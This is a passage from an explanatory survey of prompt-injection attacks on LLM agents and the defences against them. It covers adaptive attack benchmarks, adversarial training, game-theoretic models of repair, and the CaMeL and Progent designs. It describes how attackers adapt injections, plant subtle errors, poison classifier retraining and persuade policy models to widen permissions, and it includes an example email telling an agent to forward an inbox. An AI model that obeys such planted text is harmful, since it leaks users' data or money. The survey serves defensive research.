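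They tested this on ten defences and five models. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, five of the defences had kept the success rate of static attacks close to zero. The adaptive attack raised the rate for four of these five. For PIGuard, it rose from 0% to 28%. The exception was Progent, which restricts the agent's tool calls instead of judging text. A later section covers this approach.

PIGuard's 28% is well below the 49 to 71% that Nasr and colleagues recorded across four models. The gap is in the direction one would expect from the extra feedback and queries, but it doesn't cleanly measure their effect because the models and tasks also differ. Hiding a filter's scores probably helps, but it still leaves a rate that no static test had revealed.

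Ma and colleagues also found that the success of an attack depends on the user's request. They sorted tasks into those where the user specifies everything, those where the user names the action but the agent must look up details such as an amount, and those where the user tells the agent to do whatever a document says. Attacks succeeded much more often on the last kind. This is bad for filters, because legitimate text also most resembles an injection in these tasks.

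### From the first attempt to the fifteenth

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, measured how much an attacker gains by continuing after a failure. It used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as both attackers and defenders in 21 scenarios. In each contest, the attacker had up to 15 rounds and could see the defender's earlier replies, while the defender started afresh each round. There were 945 contests, 315 for each defender.

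| Defender | Broken in round 1 | Broken within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The rates were still rising at round 15, when the researchers stopped to limit cost. The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives slightly higher 15-round figures, from 8.3% to 19.0%. The tested models had no added filter, and the defenders produced text for a checker instead of running real tools. The results are still relevant to filters, which have the same problem with single-attempt tests. Two of these three models would have appeared perfectly safe if each attacker had been given only one attempt.

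Extra attempts alone were not enough for the attacker, which also needed the information from its failures. On three scenarios, Jain and colleagues compared an attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the replies with one that could not. Each had 15 attempts per contest. The attacker that could see them won 13 of 36 contests, while the other failed in all 540 of its attempts.

Memory also helped defenders. In a separate test, attackers won 57% of contests against defenders that forgot each round and 31% against defenders that remembered. An assistant that opens a new session for every email is like the defenders that forgot.

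Jain and colleagues also saved 62 winning sequences of inputs and replayed them. These worked again in 67% of trials against the model that the attacker had originally beaten, but in only 12% against the other two. Defenders can take some comfort that an attack that works on one model often fails on another. This also helps to explain why systems do so well on static tests, which use attacks developed against other systems. An adaptive attacker will have practised on the system being defended.

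### What repeated attempts add up to

The earlier formula, $1-(1-p)^k$, gives the chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts when each succeeds with probability $p$. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the security company Gray Swan found that strong attacks broke this late-2025 model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. With $p = 0.047$, the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts, which is close, but 99% for a hundred, which is far too high.

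The likely reason is that some targets are much harder than others. Let $p_i$ be the chance of success per attempt against target $i$, out of $N$ targets. The overall rate is then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[1-(1-p_i)^k\big]$$

which is never higher than the simple formula gives for the average $p_i$. Repeated attempts mostly break the easy targets again and make little progress on the hard ones. Suppose 37% of targets never break and the rest break with a probability of 7.5% per attempt. This gives 4.7%, 34% and 63% for one, ten and a hundred attempts, almost exactly the published rates. Other mixtures would fit three numbers about as well, and they would disagree about what happens at a thousand attempts. In this one the attacker has already run out of breakable targets, while in a mixture with many very small $p_i$ the rate would go on rising.

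Attackers who learn from earlier rounds can succeed more often than the formula predicts. In the tests by Jain and colleagues, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every first-round attack, so the formula with $p = 0$ predicts no successes, but attackers broke them in 8 to 10% of contests within 15 rounds. For Gemini, the first-round success rate was 1.0%, from which the formula predicts 14% within 15 rounds, and the observed rate was 16.8%.

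*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect for an automated attacker that OpenAI researchers built. The paper compares independent attempts with a series in which the attacker could read each result before writing the next attempt. For the same number of queries, the series succeeded more often, and its advantage grew with the number of queries. A single-attempt success rate is therefore of little use by itself. The formula may overstate the risk from an attacker who sends the same kind of message a hundred times and understate the risk from one who learns from each reply.

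### Rates for the newest models

The base models in these studies are already old, and newer ones resist injection much better, so the figures for Claude Opus 4.5 are mainly of historical interest. Anthropic, which makes Claude, publishes injection rates in the system card for each release. In July 2026, attacks on Opus 5 in a newer Gray Swan benchmark had a success rate of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% for fifteen, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for Opus 4.8, according to the Japanese news service TechFeed. Anthropic had retired the older benchmark because its models were close to the best possible score. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios when the model ran in Anthropic's own software.

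Later system cards report further progress. Mythos 5.1, from early September, was Anthropic's most robust model up to then on the external injection benchmark. Three weeks later, Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). The indirect figure matters more for agents. Because the two companies used different tests, their results can't be used to rank their models against each other.

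The 2.0% for Opus 5 comes from fifteen draws from a pool of 1,130 existing attacks in 28 scenarios, not from fifteen attempts by someone who reads each reply. Results for Opus 4.8 suggest that this difference could matter. On the pooled benchmark, single attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded 0.5% of the time. The technology news site VentureBeat reports that in a coding environment, an adaptive attack program from Gray Swan succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts, or 2.09% with Anthropic's extra safeguards. Some of that gap may come from the setting, since the pool also covered other kinds of work.

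Attack success rates can vary widely with the setting, so a result from a coding environment is a poor guide to the risk for an agent that clicks through websites. In figures for Opus 4.6 from February 2026, VentureBeat reported no successful attacks in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, attackers succeeded in 17.8% of cases on the first attempt and 78.6% by the two-hundredth. Safeguards lowered the 78.6% figure only to 57.1%.

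An attacker can also adapt by choosing a different goal. Benchmarks tend to use goals unrelated to the user's task, such as sending money to a stranger when the user wants a summary. In *On Task, Off Track*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested injections that leave most of the right answer intact but change one important detail, such as the starting time in a workshop announcement. They fixed the attacks in advance and allowed three attempts per case. On language tasks, the success rate against Meta-SecAlign was 3.2% for ordinary goals and 36.7% for these subtle errors. All seven models they tested were more vulnerable to the subtle errors. A wrong starting time usually does less damage than a stolen payment, but a wrong account number on a real invoice might do as much.

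### Training against an attacker that adapts

The obvious response is to train the defence against an attacker that keeps changing. Nasr and colleagues partly support this, noting that in image recognition, training on a fixed set of attacks failed. Training that searched for new attacks at every step did give protection, but only against the kinds of attack it had searched for. The recent work on agents has applied this training to the model itself instead of a separate filter, but a filter trained the same way would have the same limit.

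At OpenAI, Wallace and colleagues ran the largest effort to train an attacker and defenders together. They rewarded the attacker model, GPT-Red, for successful injections, and a varied group of defenders for resisting them and finishing the user's task. In settings taken from the contest by Dziemian and colleagues, GPT-Red found working attacks in more scenarios than human attackers had. OpenAI used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, which Wallace and colleagues call their most robust model up to that point, though they write that "robustness remains far from solved".

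*CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports more detailed results for a small model, Qwen3.5-9B. The attacker first learned to imitate successful injections. The attacker and the defender then trained against each other, and against earlier versions of each other so that neither forgot how to handle old tactics. The defender earned 1 point for finishing the task safely, lost 0.2 for failing it safely and lost 1 if the attack succeeded, so refusing every task would lose points. In the last stage, the defender learned from 5,760 examples in which stronger models had finished a task safely, some under attack and others in runs where no injection was triggered.

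On 1,187 test cases with an adaptive attacker, the attacker's success rate fell from 41.3% to 0.2%. The share of cases in which the agent finished the task safely rose from 39.6% to 76.2%, and the agent performed no worse than before when there was no attack. Adaptive training accounts for part of the improvement. When Zhang and colleagues instead trained on the same number of examples from the same stronger models, but with fixed attacks, the attacker's success rate was 15.0%.

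How much the 0.2% means depends on the attackers the model faced. The attacker in the main test could revise its injections during a task, but its weights were frozen and it came from the same base model as the defender. It also seems to have been rather weak, since it succeeded in only 0.84% of cases even against GPT-5.4, which had no CoER training. Jain and colleagues' attackers broke GPT-5.4 in 9.5% of contests, though in different scenarios.

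Zhang and colleagues ran several harder tests. When four attackers saved from training made two attempts each, the share of cases with at least one success rose to 4.97%. They also froze the finished defender and trained an attacker further against it. The same approach broke DataSentinel, but here the attacker's success rate peaked at 0.59%, counting only runs in which it had a chance to inject. This result is the best evidence for CoER, although this attacker had also started from one of the co-trained versions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that attackers built on other models could find weaknesses that theirs missed.

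One test of CoER used a new attacker, GPT-5.4, which wrote adaptive attacks on the outside benchmark AgentLAB. The attack success rate fell from 37.4% for the original model to 14.1% for CoER. This is a real improvement, but CoER's rate was still about 60 times its rate in the main test. The tasks also differ, so the new attacker may not account for the whole gap. The effect of the last training stage is more telling, because it cut the success rate from 25.8% to 0.2% against the familiar attacker but only from 15.8% to 14.1% against GPT-5.4.

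## Whether filters can catch up through testing and repair

CoER's training protected much less against an unfamiliar attacker than against the one it had trained with. The obvious next step is to find the attacks that still work, repair the defence and repeat. Whether a filter can catch up this way depends on how many attacks each repair stops and how fast new ones appear. The attacker also has the advantage of choosing an attack after the defence is in place.

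### Why moving last helps

Suppose an attacker can word an injection as an official notice or as a friendly request. A developer has one filter that stops only notices and another that stops only requests. Running both would block too much honest mail, so the developer must choose. The attacker's chance of success is then:

| | Attack worded as a notice | Attack worded as a request |
|---|---|---|
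| Notice filter | 0% | 100% |
| Request filter | 100% | 0% |

An attacker who can see which filter is running uses the wording that filter misses and always succeeds. If the developer chooses the filter by a secret coin flip, the attacker has to guess which wording to use, and half of the attacks fail.

If the developer flips once and then keeps the same filter, the secret doesn't last, because an attacker whose notice fails knows to send a request next. If the developer flips again for every message, earlier attempts reveal nothing about the next filter, but the attacker can keep trying. At least one of five attempts would succeed with probability $1-(1/2)^5$, or about 97%.

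In general, let $u(d,a)$ be the attacker's chance of success when the defender chooses $d$ and the attacker chooses $a$. Then

$$\max_a\min_d u(d,a)\;\le\;\min_d\max_a u(d,a)$$

The attacker commits first and the defender responds on the left side of the inequality, while the defender commits first on the right. The inequality holds because, for any $d_0$ and $a_0$, the defender's best reply to $a_0$ leaves the attacker with at most $u(d_0,a_0)$, and the attacker's best reply to $d_0$ gains at least that much. In the example, the left side is 0 and the right side is 1. Both sides equal 1/2 if both players can randomise in secret.

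### When people change their inputs to pass

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) studies a leader-follower game of this kind. One player, the Jury, publishes a classifier. The other, the Contestant, can then change an input $x$ to $y$ at a cost $c(x,y)$ before the Jury classifies it. Acceptance is worth 1 to the Contestant and rejection −1, so the Contestant changes the input only if the change turns a rejection into an acceptance and costs less than 2.

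Their example is a school that uses the number of books in a child's home to predict success. Parents who learn of this can buy books they never read. Suppose the school wants children from homes with more than 100 books, and a place is worth the price of 40 books to any family. The school can require 140 books, because only families that already have more than 100 will find it worthwhile to reach that number.

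This works because the cost of a change is just the price of the extra books. Hardt and colleagues call costs with a similar structure separable, and they give an efficient method for finding a nearly optimal classifier under such costs. For costs in general, they prove that even getting close to the optimum is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP.

Raising the cutoff works less well against prompt injection. In the school example, honest families also buy books to reach 140, but honest people who send emails don't know about the filter and won't reword their messages to pass it. Rewording also takes an attacker almost no effort, so a filter needs to look for something the attack can't work without. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, where removing a malware link would defeat the purpose of a spammer's message. Their method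 beat a standard classifier even when they had only rough estimates of how hard it was for spammers to change their reviews. In a payment scam, the attacker's account number serves the same purpose as the link, but honest invoices contain account numbers too.

Regular retraining doesn't necessarily solve this. A developer might judge each new filter by how well it would have done on last month's messages, but the attackers wrote those messages in response to the old filter. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) proposes comparing a series of classifiers with the best fixed one, allowing for how people would have reacted to it. In *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers*, Chen, Liu and Podimata (2019) prove that in some cases, any method that does well by either this standard or the simpler one, which scores classifiers on the inputs as they arrived, does badly by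 the other.

### Claims that no fixed filter can be complete

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), Vassilev, of the US standards agency NIST, argues that every fixed set of guardrails must miss some attacks. The argument adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, according to which no fixed set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement. Vassilev shows that if a checker accepts only statements whose proofs it can verify, some true statement about a forbidden prompt has no proof the checker would accept.

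The statement is that every program that outputs the prompt $x$ is longer than $n$ bits. Suppose the checker could verify this for some $x$. A program could then search through all forbidden prompts and all proofs until it found a verified pair, and output that prompt. This program needs only a fixed set of instructions and about $\log_2 n$ bits to store $n$, so for large $n$ it is shorter than $n$ bits, which contradicts the verified statement. The statement is still true of infinitely many forbidden prompts, because only finitely many programs are short enough to make it false.

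Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy doesn't follow from the theorem. The unprovable statement is about how far a program can compress the prompt, and a filter can block a prompt without knowing that. The theorem would apply even to a filter that blocked everything, which would miss no attacks. Vassilev's version for prompts of limited length has the same gap. The advice to keep looking for new attacks and updating the rules is sensible even without the theorem.

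Other impossibility results are sounder but cover less than their titles suggest. In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) consider software that rewrites prompts before the model reads them. They prove that it cannot simultaneously leave every safe prompt unchanged, make every unsafe one safe, and turn similar prompts into similar rewrites. They expressly exclude classifiers that block text, because blocking is an abrupt change.

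*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) covers filters that block. Its result relies on time-lock puzzles, which are calculations that nobody can finish in less than a set time. Roughly, a large model has time to work out what a text hidden in such a puzzle means, while a much faster filter can't distinguish it from an innocent one. The result assumes that these puzzles exist and shows only that some model, possibly a contrived one, has this weakness.

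*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves that no checkable set of rules can approve every safe program an agent might write without also approving an unsafe one. For example, a program might search for a counterexample to an unsolved conjecture and do something forbidden only if it finds one. Certifying that program as safe would prove the conjecture. A time limit makes every program checkable, but some checks then take nearly as long as running the program. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the difficulty came from specially built programs rather than typical ones. Pérez-Acle doesn't claim that deployed agents fail. The theorem is also about what a program might ever do, while a filter has to judge a text that an agent will read in one limited run.

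### A model of repeated repair

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, let the defence change. They call the set of available attacks $X$ the attack surface. At the start of round $t$, the defence stops the attacks in a set $D_t$ and leaves uncovered the set

$$V_t = X\setminus D_t$$

In each round, testers or victims find some attacks and the developer updates the defence. Majumdar and Chavan make three assumptions about this process:

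- Effective repair: the next version stops every attack found in this round.
- Retention: later versions still stop everything that earlier versions stopped.
- Persistent discovery: in every round, testing has at least a probability $\epsilon$ of finding each uncovered attack, whatever has happened before.

Under these assumptions, an attack survives one round with probability at most $1-\epsilon$ and $t$ rounds with probability at most $(1-\epsilon)^t$. If there are $N$ attacks, the chance that any of them is still uncovered after $t$ rounds is at most $N(1-\epsilon)^t$. This shrinks towards zero, so the repairs finish with probability 1. If $T$ is the number of rounds needed, adding up the chances that the work is still unfinished gives

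$$\mathbb{E}[T]\le\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}N(1-\epsilon)^t=\frac{N}{\epsilon}$$

Suppose there are $N = 1{,}000$ attacks and each round tests one of them at random, so $\epsilon = 1/1000$. The bound is then a million rounds, which is far too pessimistic because it treats a probability in the early rounds as if it could be as high as 1,000. Capping each term at 1, as Majumdar and Chavan also do, lowers the bound to about 7,900. The exact average is $N(1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1N)$, or about 7,485 rounds. The last ten attacks take 2,929 of those, so a filter that already stops 99% of the attacks still needs nearly two-fifths of the rounds.

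Repairing whole families of attacks at once makes a much bigger difference. If the 1,000 attacks fall into ten families of 100, and finding any one attack lets the developer stop its whole family, the average falls from 7,485 rounds to about 29.

A repair may also fail. If each attempt succeeds only half the time, the bound on the waiting time doubles, provided that a failed repair doesn't undo earlier ones.

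### When new attacks keep appearing

New tools, longer documents and longer conversations add to the attack surface. Majumdar and Chavan prove that even if the surface grows without limit, each attack is eventually covered if testing always has some chance of finding it. But there may never be a time when all attacks are covered.

For example, suppose ten new attacks appear every day and the developer repairs the filter against one a day, in order of appearance. The developer will reach attack number 500 on day 500, and will eventually reach every other attack too. But by day 500 there are 5,000 attacks, and an attacker needs only one of the 4,500 that still work.

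Majumdar and Chavan accept Vassilev's claim and use a similar sequence to explain why their result is compatible with it. Every version of a defence can be incomplete even if each attack eventually stops working, because different attacks can succeed against different versions. On a finite attack surface, the two conclusions would conflict because repairs would eventually produce a version with no gaps.

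### The assumptions in natural language

The finite theorem formally applies to text of limited length, because the number of possible texts is finite, but $N$ is enormous. An instruction with two acceptable word choices in each of 20 places has more than a million versions. Finding them all by drawing one at random each round would take about 15 million rounds. Testing and repair can therefore catch up only if one repair covers most rewordings of an attack.

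A filter is hard to repair when honest text looks the same as the attack. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of someone who emails to request a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. If the claim is true, the agent should act on it. But an attacker can send the same email, and an agent that cannot check the claim must treat the two alike. If it acts with probability $q$, the attack succeeds with probability $q$ and the honest request fails with probability $1-q$, so retraining cannot make both probabilities small.

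One test of existing filters used 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in a single clause. In one version, the sender claimed that the assistant already had authority to act, and in the other the sender made an ordinary request. The first Prompt Guard scored the email with the claim higher in 43% of comparisons, and Prompt Guard 2 did so in 59%. Guessing would give 50%. Neither filter was built to catch such claims, so the results show a gap in coverage rather than a failed repair. A developer could probably train a filter to detect claims of authority, but it would then flag true claims as well.

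An agent that can ask the department head or check a digital signature avoids the problem in this case. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their proof doesn't show that indistinguishable pairs always exist, since whether they do depends on what the agent can verify.

The coverage theorem does not penalize a filter for blocking harmless text, so a filter that blocked everything would complete all the repairs in one round. In a separate proposal, Majumdar and Chavan address this by having the developer keep a list of known attacks and a list of harmless texts. Every new version of the filter must block all the attacks and pass all the harmless texts. But an email that is an attack in one case and harmless in another belongs on both lists, and a filter whose only input is the email cannot both block and pass it.

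The lists of old attacks also help developers check that retraining hasn't undone earlier fixes. Retraining changes how a classifier scores every text, so fixing one weakness can reopen another. But passing the list doesn't prove that the filter still stops rewordings of those attacks. Attackers can also target the repair process. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that they could corrupt jailbreak classifiers by feeding poisoned examples into a retraining process that companies already use.

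Persistent discovery may be the hardest assumption to check, because it concerns attacks that nobody has found yet. A testing program that never writes in a certain style will never find attacks in that style, however long it runs. CoER's weaker results against GPT-5.4 would make sense if its training attacker rarely produced the kinds of text that GPT-5.4 wrote.

Testing can still be certain to find an attack eventually even if the chance of finding it falls each round, as long as that chance doesn't fall too fast. If the chance is 1/2 in the first round, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on, testing will eventually find the attack. If the chances are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, there is a 50% chance that testing never finds it. Developers who lose interest in an old kind of attack could let the chance of finding it fall too fast without noticing.

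In *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, Han and Zhu (2025) simulate what an attacker might try next in a jailbreak conversation to help discover attacks. They regard a conversation as stable once few nearby variations would succeed. Stability in this sense gives no assurance about attacks that start elsewhere.

### Making the search unprofitable

Even if some attacks always remain, looking for them may not be worth the effort. Majumdar and Chavan model this as a race to find one weakness. The developer first chooses how much to spend on discovery and repair, and the attacker sees this and chooses a search effort $a$. The attacker finds the weakness at rate $ra$ and the developer at rate $m$, so the attacker wins the race with probability $ra/(ra+m)$. After a win, the attacker earns $v$ per unit of time until the developer repairs the weakness, which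 takes $1/\mu$ on average. If each unit of effort costs $c$, the attacker's expected payoff is

$$U(a)=\frac{v}{\mu}\cdot\frac{ra}{ra+m}-ca$$

The first bit of effort earns $vr/(m\mu)$ per unit, and further effort earns less. If even the first bit doesn't cover its cost, the attacker's best effort is zero. This happens when

$$m\mu\;\ge\;\theta=\frac{vr}{c}$$

With $v=4$ and $r=c=1$, the threshold $\theta$ is 4. If $m$ and $\mu$ are both 1, the attacker's best effort is 1, and the attacker wins the race half the time. Doubling only the discovery rate lowers the attacker's chance to 29%. Doubling both rates reaches the threshold, so the attacker gives up. Here the attacker loses only the cost of searching; a later section covers penalties.

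The developer may not want to pay for enough testing and repair to catch up fully with the attacker. Suppose a successful attack costs the developer 8 per unit of time, raising the discovery rate by one unit costs 1.5, and raising the repair rate by one unit costs 2. If both rates start at 1, the plan with the lowest total cost is to raise both a little and accept that the attacker will still win a third of the time. This plan reduces the expected time under attack from 0.5 to 0.2 units. Majumdar and Chavan chose these numbers for illustration and did not estimate them from real attacks.

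If a language model halves the attacker's cost of searching, the developer needs twice the product of discovery and repair rates to deter the attacker. When Majumdar and Chavan set this cost very low, the developer did best to spend only on faster repair and tolerate frequent but short compromises.

That advice applies only when the attacker earns money over time, for example by reading someone's mailbox or collecting three dollars from each new victim of a licence scam. Repair comes too late to stop a single large theft. If the attacker gains a lump sum $G$, the same calculation gives a threshold of $m\ge Gr/c$, which doesn't depend on the speed of repair.

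### Attacks that combine disguises

In *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a different game to show how quickly the number of attacks can grow. They model jailbreaks, not prompt injection. The attacker has a harmful goal and disguises the request with "skills" such as metaphor, technical jargon or a poem. Choosing $k$ skills from $n$ gives $\binom{n}{k}$ combinations. The defender has a limited budget $B$ and uses one unit of it to fully protect against one goal in one combination.

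The attacker picks the combination with the weakest protection, so the defender does best to spread the budget evenly. In the basic version, protecting against one combination gives no protection against any other. If $p_i$ is the probability that the attacker has goal $i$, the attacker's success rate at equilibrium is

$$J^*=1-\frac{B}{\binom{n}{k}}\max_i p_i$$

With 30 skills, a budget of 10 and only one possible goal, the defender stops a third of the attacks that use a single skill. If attacks use two skills, there are 435 combinations and the defender stops 2.3% of attacks. With three skills, there are 4,060 combinations and the defender stops about 0.25%.

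Real filters do better than this because training on one disguise usually helps with similar ones. Wu and colleagues also analyse a more realistic version, in which protection partly carries over and heavily disguised requests produce less useful answers. Combining more skills then helps the attacker only up to a point, and the defender gets diminishing returns from extra spending.

Their experiments suggest that this carry-over matters. With ten single skills, 45% of attempts on GPT-3.5 got past the filters and produced an answer that helped the harmful goal. With the 45 possible pairs of those skills, the share rose only to 50%. For 45 unrelated combinations and the same budget, the formula gives about 88%. The comparison is rough because the measured share also depends on how useful the answers were.

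Wu and colleagues propose misleading the attacker. The system could appear to accept a harmful request but return a useless answer, so that the attacker mistakes a well-protected combination for a weak one. The defender can then concentrate the budget on that combination, and the number of other combinations no longer matters. With a budget of 10 and at most 10 possible goals, the attacker's success rate in the model falls to zero.

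In Wu and colleagues' main experiments, the share of successful attempts fell by 40 to 71%, depending on the model. They did not test whether they could fool an attacker. Instead, they forced the attack program to use the combinations that the defence handled best, so the results show only how much a successful deception would help.

They describe the approach as mechanism design, but it works only while the attacker believes the false signals. Hardt and colleagues' objection to secrecy applies here too, since outsiders can learn about a classifier from its results. Attackers running payment scams would be especially difficult to deceive, because they can check whether the money has arrived.

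## Limiting what untrusted text can make an agent do

In Majumdar and Chavan's race, the developer can make the attacker give up by testing and repairing faster or by lowering $v$, the attacker's gain from a successful attack. Lowering $v$ is mechanism design in the loose sense. For example, if the agent can pay only the payees on a permitted list, an attacker who isn't on it has nothing to gain, so the developer doesn't need to find every wording that fools the model.

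An attack can still be profitable when a filter stops most attempts. If a planted message costs $1 to write and earns $1,000 if it works, a filter that cuts its chance of success from 50% to 5% still leaves the attacker an expected profit of $49.

### A rule for agents that read strangers' text

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes a general rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger an action that harms the system or its surroundings. The rule also covers what the agent writes, because a reply can leak private data inside a web link or pass a planted instruction to another agent.

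"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" proposes that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should be unable to trigger any consequential action. According to the paper, a general-purpose agent built on current models is unlikely to meet this standard reliably, so each of the six designs it describes gives up some freedom. The strictest is the action selector. For example, a customer service model turns each request into one of a few prepared actions, such as sending a link to the customer's last order, and never sees the result. This prevents text planted in the result from influencing the model, but it also means the model can't answer questions about the result.

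A plan-then-execute agent fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any results. If the user asks it to email today's schedule to the boss, it commits to one calendar lookup and one email to the boss's address. A malicious calendar entry can't add a third call, though it can rewrite the whole body of the email.

In a map-reduce design, a separate model call reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as whether the document is an invoice. An attacker can use an injection to get a document counted as an invoice, but a fake invoice would achieve the same thing. Context minimisation helps against direct injection. After the model turns a customer's request into a database query, the software deletes the request from the context, so a demand for a discount hidden in the request can't affect the reply.

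CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) combines the two remaining designs. The first, which Willison proposed in 2023, uses a privileged model that has tools but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model that reads the text but has no tools. In the second, the agent writes a program for the whole task before any untrusted text arrives.

### One email task in CaMeL

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise their last 20 emails and send the summary to their boss, at an address the user supplies. One of the emails is from a stranger and contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address.

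The privileged model, or planner, sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, it writes its plan in a restricted form of the programming language Python. Simplified, the program might be:

```
emails  = read_emails(recent=20)
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these emails", emails)
send_email(to="john.doe@company.com", body=summary)
```

Ordinary software called an interpreter runs the program. It fetches the emails and stores them in a variable that the planner never sees. The quarantined model then reads them and writes the summary. If it follows the stranger's instruction, it can change the text of the summary, but it can't add a fourth line to the program.

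The interpreter also labels every value with its sources and with the people allowed to read it. Anything computed from a value inherits these labels, so only people allowed to read all 20 emails may read the summary. Before sending the summary, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that a developer wrote in advance. A policy might block sending private data to anyone who isn't allowed to read it. If John Doe isn't allowed to read one of the emails, the interpreter stops the call, and the system can ask the user to approve it.

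A fixed plan would not be enough without the labels. Suppose the user had asked the agent to send the summary to whoever organised Monday's meeting. The quarantined model would have to find the organiser's address in the emails, and the stranger could plant a false one. The program would then run exactly as the planner wrote it, but send the summary to the stranger. The label shows that the address came from an email, so a policy can block its use.

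### What a fixed plan costs

CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026). None of the injections CaMeL is meant to stop succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent.

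The loss may exceed seven percentage points on other tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks that a coordinating agent divides among four specialists. Running CaMeL on each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 points across five models, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The researchers had switched off all policies, so policies did not cause these failures. The tasks failed mostly because the planner had committed to a program before it saw the data.

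AgentDojo rarely exposes this weakness. Only 6 of its 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan or permissions midway, as Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) note in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*. In their example, an agent must fetch last week's sales from a billing service whose web address has changed. An ordinary agent would read the error message, look up the new address and try again. CaMeL's planner could include a branch for this error, but it can't include one for everything that might go wrong. In debugging, for example, each test result determines what to try next.

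### The same task under Progent

Tianneng Shi, who also led the work on PromptArmor, took a different approach in *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025). The agent's model reads everything and chooses each step as usual, but an action gate checks every tool call before it runs.

For the email task, a policy-writing model would read the user's request and the list of tools, then write rules for this task alone. One rule might allow the agent to read the 20 most recent emails, and another might allow it to send mail only to John Doe's address. If the stranger's instruction leads the agent's model to try to send the inbox elsewhere, the gate compares the call's name and arguments with the rules without using a model, finds no match and blocks the call. The gate returns an error message with a reminder of the user's task, and the agent can still send the summary.

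However, the rules in this example don't restrict the body of the email. If the stranger persuades the agent to paste the whole inbox into the message to John Doe, the gate will let it through. CaMeL tracks where data came from, so it could stop this message if John Doe wasn't a permitted reader.

Progent's advantage is that it can handle tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads. In Shi and colleagues' main example, the user asks the agent to do whatever is on a to-do list that Alice emailed. At first the rules allow only a search for that email. The task on the list is to summarize recent mail and post the summary to the user's own Slack account. The policy-writing model then proposes new rules that let the agent read mail and post to Slack.

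An SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, compares the new policy with the old one. If $A(P)$ is the set of tool calls that policy $P$ allows, a new policy $P'$ takes effect automatically only if

$$A(P')\subseteq A(P)$$

Any other change needs approval. Letting the agent post to Slack needs approval, but restricting the posts to the user's own account, once the agent has looked it up, does not. If an injection causes the policy-writing model to request permission to send email, that request needs approval too. The agent's permissions can therefore only shrink between approvals, even if an attacker controls both models. But Alice's list and the injection both reach the agent as emails and lead to requests for more permissions, so the approver has to tell them apart.

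Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer. These were static tests, and the attack success rate is the share of attack scenarios:

| Setting | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First policy only, with no updates | 2.5% |
| Updates on, every expansion approved | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

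The agent solved about as many tasks with Progent as without it, and only 6% of the policy updates were expansions that would need approval. The main result of 1.0% comes from the setting that approves everything, which Shi and colleagues chose to represent a careless user, so the guarantee about shrinking permissions did not contribute to it. Most attacks failed because GPT-4o wrote sensible rules and the gate enforced them.

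Progent did slightly worse on another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, where the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In most of the attacks that still succeeded, the attacker's tool had a name and description much like those of a tool the task needed. Handwritten rules brought the rate to zero, but someone would have to write them for every kind of task.

### Attacks written for the gate

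Persuasive text has no effect on Progent's gate, but it may influence the model that updates the gate's rules. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues wrote an attack that tries to make this model add a rule allowing the attacker's action, by presenting the action as a harmless step that the user has already authorised. They work at LaunchSafe, which builds its own security tools on the same principle as Progent.

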